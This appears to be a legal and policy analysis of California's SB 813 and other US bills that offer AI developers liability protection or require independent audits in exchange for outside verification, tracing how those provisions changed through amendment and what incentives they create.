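An approved MRO would audit a developer to check that it had taken "heightened care" and followed best practices before and after release. The MRO could bring in security firms to attack the model, and would have to withdraw the certificate if the model stopped meeting its requirements. Every year it would report its results to the Legislature and the Attorney General, including the repairs it had ordered and whether developers had made them. The Attorney General could revoke an MRO's approval if its plan was materially misleading, if it systematically ignored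 the plan or lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had certified caused significant harm.

The bill did not specify how much of a model an MRO had to see. One MRO might have demanded internal test results and unfiltered versions of the model, and another might have relied mostly on interviews and company paperwork. If the Attorney General accepted both MROs' plans, their certificates would have had the same effect in court.

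Others besides the developer could use the certificate as a defense to nearly every injury or property claim. In the earlier example of the tenant poisoned by carbon monoxide, the landlord who deployed the chatbot could have used the developer's certificate.

### The arguments over the 2025 bill

Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored the bill, which in California means it proposed the measure and campaigned for it. McNerney's text opened with findings that a lower risk of lawsuits encourages investment, and also greater care, because companies would have to meet high standards to earn the protection. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate, but that independent experts could keep revising their standards while still answering to the government. The Reason Foundation, a free-market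 think tank, liked the predictability of a voluntary scheme in *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, but warned lawmakers against deciding too early which rules should exist and who should judge a company's good faith.

Speed is a good reason to let private experts write standards, but a much weaker reason to protect the companies that meet them from lawsuits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) separates the two. It calls independent evaluation a strong policy aim, but suggests that the trust of customers, consumers and government buyers might be enough of a reward.

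To show what the legal protection could do, they imagined a developer that gets a certificate for self-driving software and sells it to a company with a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The Attorney General could revoke the MRO's approval, but that would not compensate anyone. The example assumes a court would not call the company's behavior "intentional misconduct", a term the bill left undefined. This is a fair assumption because the company knew about a danger but did not mean to hit anybody.

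The staff also saw that companies using a certified model would have a reason not to examine it, because the less they knew, the harder it would be to show that they had caused harm on purpose. Earlier research on self-auditing describes firms that prefer not to investigate their own products. SB 813 might have persuaded developers to investigate theirs, while discouraging customers from examining the models they used.

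The staff's other main criticism was that certification would become a ceiling on developers' safety efforts. They contrasted SB 813 with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed, which would have set a minimum by requiring developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards. Under SB 813, a developer would have had little legal reason to do more than its certifier asked. Similarly, in the previous section's numerical example, complete protection would lead the developer to pay for the test but skip the repair. Supporters could answer that the MRO would refuse the certificate until the developer fixed the hazard. The safety benefit would then depend almost entirely on the MRO, which the Attorney General would have had to supervise mainly through the MRO's annual report and its audit of its own independence.

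In a joint letter to the committee, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity gave a more extreme example, in which an armed AI drone accidentally brings down a passenger plane. They said the developer would keep its protection even if the Attorney General had already taken action against the MRO and the MRO had begun to withdraw the certificate. This follows from the bill's text, under which protection depended only on whether the certificate was valid on the day of the crash.

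The coalition also objected to giving private bodies public power on such loose terms. The Attorney General would have had to approve an MRO even if no applicant was good enough, and could not have revoked approval over a misleading plan unless the plan was "materially" misleading, or over harm unless the harm was "significant". The coalition would have preferred the Legislature to regulate AI like other dangerous products. Consumer Attorneys of California thought that courts could already take good standards into account, and that injured people should not lose their rights because an MRO's standards were poor.

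Fathom had a stake in the outcome. It told the committee's staff that it was one of probably only a handful of organizations with the expertise to become MROs. CITED and its partners doubted that any other organization in the country could qualify. Fathom may well have understood the work better than most, but its stake gave legislators reason to discount its view of how much protection a certificate deserved.

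Industry groups also opposed the bill, even though their members stood to gain the protection. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" had no objective meaning and that the Attorney General's office lacked technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to use established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and worried that MROs would get too little input from industry.

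### From a defense to a presumption, and then to nothing

McNerney agreed to drop the defense at the committee's hearing on April 29, 2025, and the committee approved the amended bill 10 to 0. The new text, printed on May 1, replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which a plaintiff could overcome with contrary evidence. The presumption covered only developers, so the landlord and the owner of the self-driving fleet would have lost their protection. MROs would certify particular models and applications rather than companies, and the Attorney General would write minimum requirements for the MROs' plans.

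The change removed most of the bill's legal value to developers. Under California's Evidence Code, some presumptions shift the burden of proof, while weaker ones disappear once the other side produces enough contrary evidence. SB 813's wording resembled the weaker kind. A certified developer could still have used the presumption before trial to ask the judge to end a case in which the plaintiff had found no evidence of carelessness, but such a plaintiff would probably have lost anyway.

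The bill went next to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the committee's staff expected that selecting the MROs would create a possibly significant but unknown amount of work for the Department of Justice. They also thought the presumption might encourage people to bring additional claims, which would cost the courts about $10,500 for each eight-hour day. This is an odd prediction, since the presumption favored defendants. Their suggestion that arguments over the presumption would make cases longer and more complicated is easier to believe. The committee held the bill on May 23, which stopped it for the rest of the year.

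On January 5, 2026, McNerney amended the bill to delete the whole section on lawsuits, including the presumption. The text that the Senate passed on January 27, by 31 votes to 7, had no provision on liability. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), dated January 23, leaves the presumption out of its description of the bill but still discusses what the presumption would cost the courts, in a passage carried over from 2025.

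The January text gave the Attorney General's role to a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, whose members could not own shares in AI companies or go to work for a certifier within a year of leaving. The commission would approve independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would do much the same work as MROs, again for three-year terms. An IVO's plan had to be more precise than an MRO's, defining an acceptable level, measurements and targets for each risk the IVO proposed to verify. The bill no longer offered developers any protection in court.

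Fathom's letter of support still praised the bill for combining "legal risk mitigation" with business incentives, although the clause that reduced legal risk was gone. The letter compared IVOs with the board that writes American accounting standards, the federal government's cybersecurity frameworks and the LEED rating for environmentally friendly buildings. These are useful examples of standards that outside experts keep up to date, but companies follow them for different reasons. Listed companies follow accounting standards because securities regulators require them to. Building developers pay for a LEED rating largely because buyers and tenants value it, and the January version of SB 813 relied on AI customers to value an IVO's verification in the same way.

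TechNet told legislators, accurately, that the bill "lacks clear incentives". A developer that submitted to verification would have had to pay for it and disclose its risks and incidents, and would have received only a certificate in return. But TechNet had also opposed the March 2025 version, which offered about as strong an incentive as a legislature could create. The lack of a reward is therefore unlikely to have been its main objection, and it disliked the idea of a separate Californian scheme throughout.

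The January analysis also lists Consumer Attorneys, CITED and its partners as opponents, even though the provision they had attacked most strongly no longer existed. Some of these positions may have been left over from 2025, like the note about court costs. The analysis for the July hearing lists none of these groups as opponents.

### Two tiers of standards

In June 2026 McNerney rewrote the bill so that a seven-member commission would write two tiers of standards. The commission would sit inside the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which was about to open. A "minimum compliance standard" would set out how to judge whether an AI system met the requirements of California law. An "advanced safety standard" would identify systems that substantially exceeded the minimum and had demonstrably good results. The new text made IVOs auditors qualified to apply the advanced standard and no longer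 had them issue and withdraw certificates.

The language about lawsuits returned at a hearing on July 1. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that McNerney agreed to a package of amendments in response to comments from interested groups. Under one amendment, if an AI system allegedly caused harm, an audit of the system under a standard published by the commission would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The committee staff did not name who had requested this amendment.

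This version would have made it fairly easy for a judge to work out which audits counted, because the commission would have had to publish each standard and state which law it served, its tier and the type of system it covered. A developer with an audit under the advanced standard could have argued that it had done more than the law required. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, saw the advanced tier as a credible way for developers to show this. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, also liked that the state would choose the goals and qualified experts would verify that AI systems met them.

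The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field well enough to write such standards, and that established bodies use thousands of experts over many years to do so. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow California's ordinary rulemaking procedure, with public notice and a chance to comment. The Chamber wanted to weaken the bill, but its question was reasonable, because standards that judges and juries would consult deserve that kind of scrutiny.

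The commission would also probably have cost tens of millions of dollars for experts, staff, offices and rulemaking, according to an Assembly analysis that CalMatters reproduces. California's Department of Technology worried that the commission's work would overlap with SB 53, the state's 2025 law requiring the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. McNerney dropped the commission and both tiers on August 24, probably in part because of the cost.

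### What Newsom signed

The Assembly passed the final text on August 30 by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate agreed to it the same day with no votes against. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists 37 senators in favor in the bill's history but 39 in the roll call. Newsom signed the bill on September 9, and it became Chapter 179 of California's laws for 2026.

The final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the Government Operations Agency, which already oversees the state's technology department, designate IVOs. An IVO is now an auditor chosen for its expertise in assessing AI risks, and it may charge the companies it assesses. By January 1, 2028, the agency must decide what IVOs have to include in their applications, how it will judge them, and when it will suspend or remove them. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

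No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo any audit. The law does not specify what a developer must let an IVO see if it hires one, and it does not protect independent researchers. The state must make clear that publishing its requirements does not endorse any AI system. Promotional material from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office fairly described the bill as a voluntary, flexible framework, though "framework" may suggest more than the law contains.

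Each IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency uses all the time it has, the first reports will arrive in 2029. They will summarize the IVO's standards and methods and describe any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. The 2025 bill would also have required an MRO to report its overall results and whether developers had made the repairs it ordered. The final law does not require this, so legislators could receive every IVO's report without learning whether any IVO had found a dangerous model.

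The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO. The March 2025 bill ordered the Attorney General to approve at least one MRO, a requirement that CITED and its partners criticized because there might be no good applicants. The agency now has to prepare the criteria but has no explicit duty to designate anyone. This addresses their criticism, but the scheme may start late or remain very small.

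On the same day, Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. Her 2025 version would have enrolled auditors who carry out audits required by law and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. The registry is a broad list of auditors who check compliance, and it complements SB 813's more select group with the expertise to assess AI risks. For part of the summer, SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also passed, but McNerney removed that condition in August.

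AB 1405 and SB 813 try to remove a practical obstacle to mandatory AI audits. Business groups had argued against earlier audit requirements partly because there was no agreed way to decide who could audit AI or which rules auditors should follow. When the Assembly voted on SB 813, California still had no law requiring independent audits of AI systems. A list of qualified auditors would make such a requirement easier to pass, which may be the more important effect of both laws. Until one passes, auditors will depend on companies that choose to hire them.

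### Why Anthropic supported a law with so little in it for developers

By the end of August, the registered supporters of SB 813 were Anthropic, Fathom and the AI safety advocacy group Encode. Anthropic wrote that ordinary AI audits check a company's internal controls, whereas IVOs would have the expertise to test advanced models and "check the homework" of developers. It called the bill a simple but important step, and said more work remained before developers would be required to have safeguards that independent experts evaluate.

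In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared advanced AI models to aircraft and argued that the law should require testing by outsiders and let the government block unsafe models. Anthropic also asked governments to publish standards for evaluators, consider licensing them, and help pay for them. SB 813 provided the beginnings of a licensing system, so Anthropic could support it as preparation for the law it wanted, even though the bill gave the company almost no help in court.

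Anthropic may have commercial reasons too. It already lets in outside evaluators, and an official designation would make their favorable findings more convincing to customers. If buyers came to expect an IVO's assessment, rivals that keep evaluators out would come under pressure. The law also imposes no obligations on developers that don't take part, so Anthropic gives up little by supporting it.

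OpenAI was not on the final list of supporters, but both it and Anthropic had publicly backed an Illinois bill that went further by requiring annual audits of large developers. That bill offered them no immunity, so their support weakens the argument that a legislature must protect leading developers from lawsuits to get their cooperation. However, supporting a bill is much easier than handing over a model and its records.

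### What section 8898.4 adds to ordinary law

The remaining legal reward comes from a single sentence in section 8898.4 of the Government Code. If someone claims that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm, "the fact that an audit has been performed" under a standard "identified under this chapter" is relevant but not conclusive.

In a negligence case, this mostly repeats what courts already do. American courts have long treated industry practice as evidence of reasonable care without letting an industry define it. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the judges thought careful owners would have. California's standard jury instruction on custom likewise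 allows jurors to consider what others in the field do, but following a custom does not excuse unreasonable conduct. Courts generally treat compliance with safety regulations in a similar way, because a careful company may need to do more than the minimum.

Even without SB 813, a developer could therefore have shown a jury a serious audit, as Consumer Attorneys argued in 2025. The new sentence makes it harder for a plaintiff to have the audit excluded as irrelevant. It also stops a developer from arguing that the audit settles the case, which may help plaintiffs slightly.

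Section 8898.4 could make more difference in strict product liability claims, where evidence of the company's good conduct is often irrelevant. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), which concerned a pickup truck sold without electronic stability control, the California Supreme Court held that evidence of industry practice may be admissible if it helps the jury weigh the risks and benefits of a design, but not simply to show that the manufacturer behaved reasonably. Because Section 8898.4 is not limited to negligence, a developer might argue that the Legislature has made audits relevant in every kind of AI injury case. A court could instead read the provision narrowly and keep the rule from *Kim*. People who sue chatbot companies often bring both types of claim, so a judge will probably have to decide this question eventually.

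The sentence covers only the fact that an audit took place. If a developer wants the jury to believe the auditor's conclusions, it must still satisfy the usual hearsay rules, perhaps by calling the auditor as a witness. The tenant's lawyer could then ask the auditor whether anyone had mentioned the engineer's warning about gas appliances. The jury may also hear about an audit that the developer did not pass. If the audit found serious problems, the plaintiff will be the one who wants to use it.

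It is harder to tell which audits count. In the July version, an audit counted if it was of the system in question and under a standard the commission had published. The August amendments changed "published" to "identified", deleted the words requiring the audit to be "on the system or model", and removed the commission's power to write standards. The agency now has to "identify and consider" existing standards, guidelines and best practices only when deciding how to choose IVOs. It must publish its own requirements and criteria, but no longer has to publish a list of standards for audits.

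There are at least three ways to read what is left:

- The standards could be the ones the agency considers when it decides how to judge IVOs. Many of these would be rules for conducting a proper audit, so an audit might follow them perfectly without anyone having tested whether the model gives dangerous advice. The agency may also consider guidelines written by AI developers, which raises the possibility of a company citing an audit based on its own rules.
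- They could be standards that come out of the working groups, which have to give their views on "the identification of standards". This is closest to the July plan. But the groups only advise the agency, and the law does not explain how a standard they suggest would become official.
- They could be the methods that an IVO submits in its application and that the agency accepts when it designates the IVO. This would make the designation more useful to developers, but it stretches the word "identified", because the IVO would have chosen the standard and the agency would only have approved the applicant.

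The first reading follows the wording most closely, because the agency's only direct duty to identify standards is in that part of the law, but it is also the least useful for safety. Whichever reading the courts adopt, the sentence can hardly apply until the agency identifies a standard.

The law's definition of an audit may also be too narrow to include technical tests of models. It defines a "covered AI audit" as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Anthropic supported IVOs because they would go beyond this and test the models. Section 8898.4 refers only to "an audit", so a judge would have to decide whether technical testing by an IVO qualifies. If it does not, the statute would explicitly support a review of a company's procedures, while a direct test of the model that hurt someone would have to rely on the general rules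 of evidence. The developer would probably get the test admitted anyway, but it is strange for a law about expert evaluators to leave this open.

The reward is therefore very small. In the previous section's example, the developer tests its system and repairs the hazard only if its chance of having to pay afterwards drops from 80% to below 50%. A provision confirming that the jury may hear about an audit is unlikely to reduce the chance that much, particularly when the jury could have heard about the audit before the bill.

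The law might instead influence developers by making it riskier not to have an audit. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group and the last registered opponent, complained that the undefined "identified standards" could lead courts to expect audits that are supposed to be voluntary. The law partly guards against this by not requiring audits and by not making anyone liable "solely" for failing to meet a standard. But a plaintiff's lawyer could still ask why a developer ignored an audit that its competitors had bought, and a jury could weigh the answer alongside other evidence.

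For people who want more outside testing, the alliance's complaint is a point in the law's favor. In the same example, the developer would test and repair if its chance of liability without testing rose from 50% to more than 68%, even if test records remained as damaging as before. Section 8898.4 alone is too weak to raise it that much. If audits by IVOs become common, though, the ordinary rules on industry practice would also raise that chance, and a developer that refused an audit would find its refusal harder to justify.

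## Other American bills: protection for disclosure and testing, and audits required by law

Legislators elsewhere in the United States have proposed much stronger protection for AI developers than California ended up giving, sometimes without requiring any outside access in return. Others would require developers to hire auditors, without offering a reward.

### Protection for publishing documents

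In June 2025, U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the RISE Act (*S. 2081*). The bill would make a developer immune from lawsuits over errors its AI product makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both up to date. The model card describes the training data, the developer's testing methods and results, and the product's intended uses and limits. The model specification sets out the instructions that shape the product's behavior. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety, and it would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals the known ways the product fails.

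Suppose a pediatrician asks an AI product for a dose, the product misplaces the decimal point, and a child is seriously injured. Under the bill, the family could sue the pediatrician, but it could generally sue the developer only for recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing. According to the bill's findings, professionals already have a duty to understand their tools. That is a good argument for limiting the developer's liability when a competent doctor would have noticed the error, but a poor one when she could not have caught it even after reading every document.

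The RISE Act doesn't require anyone outside the developer to examine the product. The model card has to be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, so light testing is enough if the whole industry tests lightly. The bill might even discourage some testing. A developer that discovers a serious new way for its product to fail has 30 days to update the documents, and it loses its immunity if it doesn't and the omission causes harm. A developer that doesn't look for failures has nothing to add, and a plaintiff would have to show that not looking was reckless. Publishing the documents would still help outside researchers a little, because they could compare a product's behavior with its instructions.

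Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in 2026, offered a similar bargain for the largest harms. It would have protected developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, unless they had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer had to publish its safety protocols and transparency reports. Liability is already a weak deterrent against harms this large, and SB 3444 would have removed most of that deterrent.

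Publishing documents is much less of a burden for a developer than letting outsiders test its models, so a legislature has little need to give up injured people's claims in exchange for publication. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish similar information without granting them immunity.

### Defenses for companies that test their own systems

Texas rewards companies for testing their AI systems, even when their own employees do the testing. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, the Attorney General cannot hold a company liable for a violation that the company discovered through testing, including adversarial testing. Private individuals cannot sue under the act, so the defense does not deprive them of any claim under it. As worded, the defense requires the company to discover the violation but not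 to fix it, although a separate provision gives companies 60 days to fix violations after the Attorney General notifies them.

The defense will probably matter little, because most of the act's prohibitions depend on intent, and a company usually knows its own intent without adversarial testing. These prohibitions apply to AI that somebody built or used for a harmful purpose, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully.

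Colorado's 2024 AI act had a better defense. The act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company could defend itself against the state's Attorney General by showing that it had found a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, had fixed it, and otherwise followed a recognized framework for managing AI risks. This resembles the conditional reward in the earlier numerical example, which protects only developers that fix the hazard. As with the other state's defense, a company could qualify without giving outsiders access. Colorado postponed the act and then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, so nobody learned whether the defense would have led companies to test more.

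### Protection in return for outside verification

The policy writer Dean Ball made the best-known case for giving developers legal protection in exchange for outside scrutiny in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposed that government license private bodies to certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew the certification. The government could revoke the license of a private body that overlooked violations.

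Ball's protection is narrower than the one in California's SB 813 as it stood in March 2025. Under his plan, the tenant poisoned by carbon monoxide could still sue the developer, because neither she nor her landlord misused the model. But some of the worst risks come from misuse. If a customer used a model to help make a pathogen, a court hearing a negligence case would examine whether the developer's safeguards should have stopped him. Under Ball's plan, the certifier would settle most of that question in advance, so the public would depend heavily on how closely the certifier had examined the safeguards.

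The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), as introduced, resembles California's abandoned scheme. The state's commissioner of commerce would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and developers and businesses that use AI could voluntarily seek verification. If someone later sued over an injury or property damage, the court would apply a rebuttable presumption "against liability". Unlike California's 2025 presumption of reasonable care, this presumption would cover product liability claims, and it would apparently protect businesses that use AI as well as developers.

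However, the presumption applies only if the injury came from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and did verify. This limit is an improvement on the all-purpose certificate in the March 2025 text of SB 813. In the tenant's case, a developer whose IVO had checked only for help with cyberattacks would get no protection. If the IVO had checked for dangerous household advice, the developer would have the presumption, and the tenant would try to rebut it with the engineer's email. The bill does not specify how much evidence she would need.

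Under SF 4636, an IVO would have to withdraw its verification from a developer that failed to carry out corrective actions. The IVO's plan would also have to require developers to disclose risks they had detected, including before verification. A developer that hid the engineer's warning would break those rules, but it would still have the presumption if its verification was in force on the day of the accident. Critics of California's bill used the example of an armed drone to illustrate the same flaw.

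The commissioner would have to revoke an IVO's license if a product it verified caused material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, though the commissioner could first let the IVO correct the problem. This would give IVOs a strong reason to examine products carefully. It might also lead them to turn away risky products, since one bad accident could threaten the license of even a careful IVO.

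Other states have moved more cautiously. Ohio legislators have proposed an IVO scheme in HB 628, and Connecticut's SB 5 includes a pilot. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* orders a legislative commission to study whether an IVO framework is feasible and report by November 1, 2026. The commission must consider whether the risks can be measured, what standards already exist, and what a licensing scheme would cost, but it isn't instructed to consider protection from lawsuits. Virginia could therefore do as California has done and license verifiers without giving developers any legal reason to hire them.

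### Audits as a legal duty

Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported, requires large developers to undergo an annual third-party audit and gives them no immunity in return. New York legislators have also proposed an audit requirement, in S10373 and its Assembly counterpart, A11636.

The most detailed federal texts came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). According to Capitol Releases, after seven weeks of comments they turned its provisions on advanced AI into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Both texts cover "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

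| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire auditors | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | For an annual audit: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. For an IVO: more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| How often | Twice a year | Yearly for the audit; at least every six months for IVO reports |
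| What auditors may see | Unredacted records, staff and systems, subject to "access limitations" the developer may impose | The same for IVOs, without those two words; other auditors may have to work on site and limit their notes |
| What the public sees | No audit report | A summary and a redacted copy of each report |
| State laws barred | Those specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting |
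| Expiry | Three years after enactment | None |

The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act would check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. An IVO would have to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, but only the very largest developers would need an IVO. That requirement would begin a year after the Commerce Department first licensed an IVO able to do the work, so slow licensing would delay it.

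An IVO would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, considering the probability and size of both. This judgment is extremely difficult, and the bill lets each IVO choose its methods, subject to the department's approval. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this to writing technical standards into law, because best practice keeps changing. Fathom, which also sponsored SB 813, expects competition between verifiers to improve their methods. Competition could also push verifiers to charge less and be more lenient, so the quality of their work would depend heavily on how strictly the department uses its power to license them.

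Neither text protects developers from lawsuits. The June draft expressly preserves remedies under state common law, including negligence, and the July text leaves generally applicable state laws in place. Both protect auditors. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless someone proved by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The drafters took this immunity from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, and one sentence of the June draft still refers to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the injured person.

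The case for this immunity is reasonable, since few small nonprofits would assess a model if one disaster could bankrupt them. But if a careless assessment contributed to a disaster, the developer would have money at stake and the assessor would not.

The July text also requires developers to open their models to the IVO, but doesn't quite require them to fix what it finds. A developer must describe what it has done or plans to do about each recommendation. The IVO must tell the developer whether that is enough, and the developer must forward that opinion to the Commerce Department. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file a report, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting the IVO's advice. The government could restrict the model only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". For less urgent problems, pressure would have to come from publicity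 and the possibility that an injured person's lawyer would read the published report.

### Relief from state law as a reward to the whole industry

The Obernolte and Trahan bills would also have given developers protection from state regulation, which lawyers call preemption. Roll Call's headline was *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and preemption dominated much of the argument afterward.

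Unlike a legal defense, which a developer gets by meeting conditions, preemption covers every developer as soon as the bill becomes law. The June draft would have barred states from specifically regulating the development of any AI model, including models from companies too small to need an audit. Those companies would have gained the relief without opening their models to outsiders. In the earlier numerical example, preemption lowers a developer's costs by the same amount whether or not the developer tests, so it cannot affect that choice. It can promote testing only by winning the industry's support for a bill whose other provisions require it.

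The June draft's timing would also have posed a risk to the public. Developers had a year to hire their first IVO, and the audits and the preemption both expired after three years. A company that waited until the deadline would have had three years of preemption but only about two years of audits.

The July text narrowed the preemption but removed its expiry date. Capitol Releases reports that the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. But in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers. The June draft had included protection for them.

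Under the July text, states could not have demanded deeper access than the federal minimum. Among other things, it bars them from requiring a developer to provide model weights, training data or source code for an audit concerned with catastrophic risk. But the ban covers laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a voluntary scheme like Minnesota's imposes none on developers. Rewards might therefore have become the main way for a state to encourage more outside access than Congress required.

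Anthropic went further in a draft bill that leaked in October. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would have required outside evaluations but let evaluators certify themselves. It would also have preempted state laws on frontier AI, including Illinois's SB 315, and required the Commerce Department to get a court order to stop a dangerous model. Developers would have received protection from both state and federal regulators in return for audits that nobody checked. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome service. Anthropic responded that the preemption language was not precise enough and that it would revise it.

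By then the trade had become much harder to sell. A coalition letter to Senate leaders from ARI (2026) and other groups, sent in September after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, asked for mandatory independent audits and urged Congress not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Public Knowledge signed it too. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three new proposals, none of which preempts stronger state laws:

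- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs, but a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people.

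The SAFE AI Act is the opposite of a safe harbor, but it might reduce developers' fear of testing. If a developer has to pay whether or not it was careless, a report showing that it knew about a hazard hurts its case less. The report could still help a victim prove that the model caused the harm.

None of these measures has passed. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed the July bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that no AI bill approved by a House committee over the summer had reached a full House vote. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the RISE Act, like any other bill, will lapse if it has not passed by then.

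### Official goodwill

While Congress debated, the Trump administration obtained access to models without a statute. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order promised developers nothing specific in return and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Their incentive to take part was the goodwill of a government that buys AI products, controls their export and could make a release very difficult.

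Events that month showed developers why the government's goodwill might matter. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. A developer deciding whether to share a model early would have good reason to consider what might happen if it refused.

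The administration later extended this approach to outside auditors. Six companies signed a White House accord in September, and in December they agreed to dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each hire an external auditor by December 31. By the end of January, they also plan to have minimum internal standards for safety controls and aim to have an independent board committee to review compliance.

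Voluntary action has been faster than legislation. About three months passed between the accord and a deadline for hiring auditors, while the FRONTIER Act would have allowed a year after passage for the first annual audit. The voluntary approach also leaves injured people's right to sue intact.

But a company could keep the promise by hiring an auditor on December 31 and showing the auditor little. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Outsiders also cannot easily judge the earlier arrangement for government access. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer that cooperates has no legal claim to favorable treatment, and one on good terms with officials might get it without giving much access. Under a statutory defense, a judge can at least check whether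 the developer met the conditions.

The July FRONTIER text would have given developers some protection from this kind of informal pressure. It made the bill's emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order would have lapsed within 45 days, and the developer could have demanded a hearing at which the government had to justify the order. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a developer might have valued this protection more than another defense against negligence claims. But like preemption, it would have applied to all frontier developers, regardless of how much access they gave.

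### What rewards can add to a mandate

Once the law requires testing, general protection from lawsuits does more harm than good. In the earlier example, a developer facing an 80% chance of liability after testing prefers not to test. A mandate removes that option, which makes fixing the hazard the cheapest choice. If the legislature then added protection that cut the chance of liability to 20%, leaving the hazard in place would cost slightly less than fixing it.

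This calculation assumes that the auditor finds the hazard, but a developer that admits auditors only because it must can still answer slowly, interpret "reasonably necessary" narrowly and volunteer nothing. Rewards could help if they went only to developers that did more than the law required. A regulator might order fewer extra assessments of a developer that gives evaluators white-box access, time to design new tests and the right to publish their findings. It could also reduce fines for developers that report problems before an auditor discovers them. The state would give up some oversight or fine revenue, but injured people could still bring the same claims.

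Rewards could also reach companies that the mandates leave out. A start-up that spent $300 million on AI over three years would fall below both spending thresholds in the July text. The Commerce Department could have raised those thresholds, and the one for computing power, but not lowered them. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models below a fixed limit, so the number of capable models outside the mandate could grow. Protection from lawsuits may not attract small companies that could never pay a large judgment anyway. Help with the cost of testing would probably persuade more of them.

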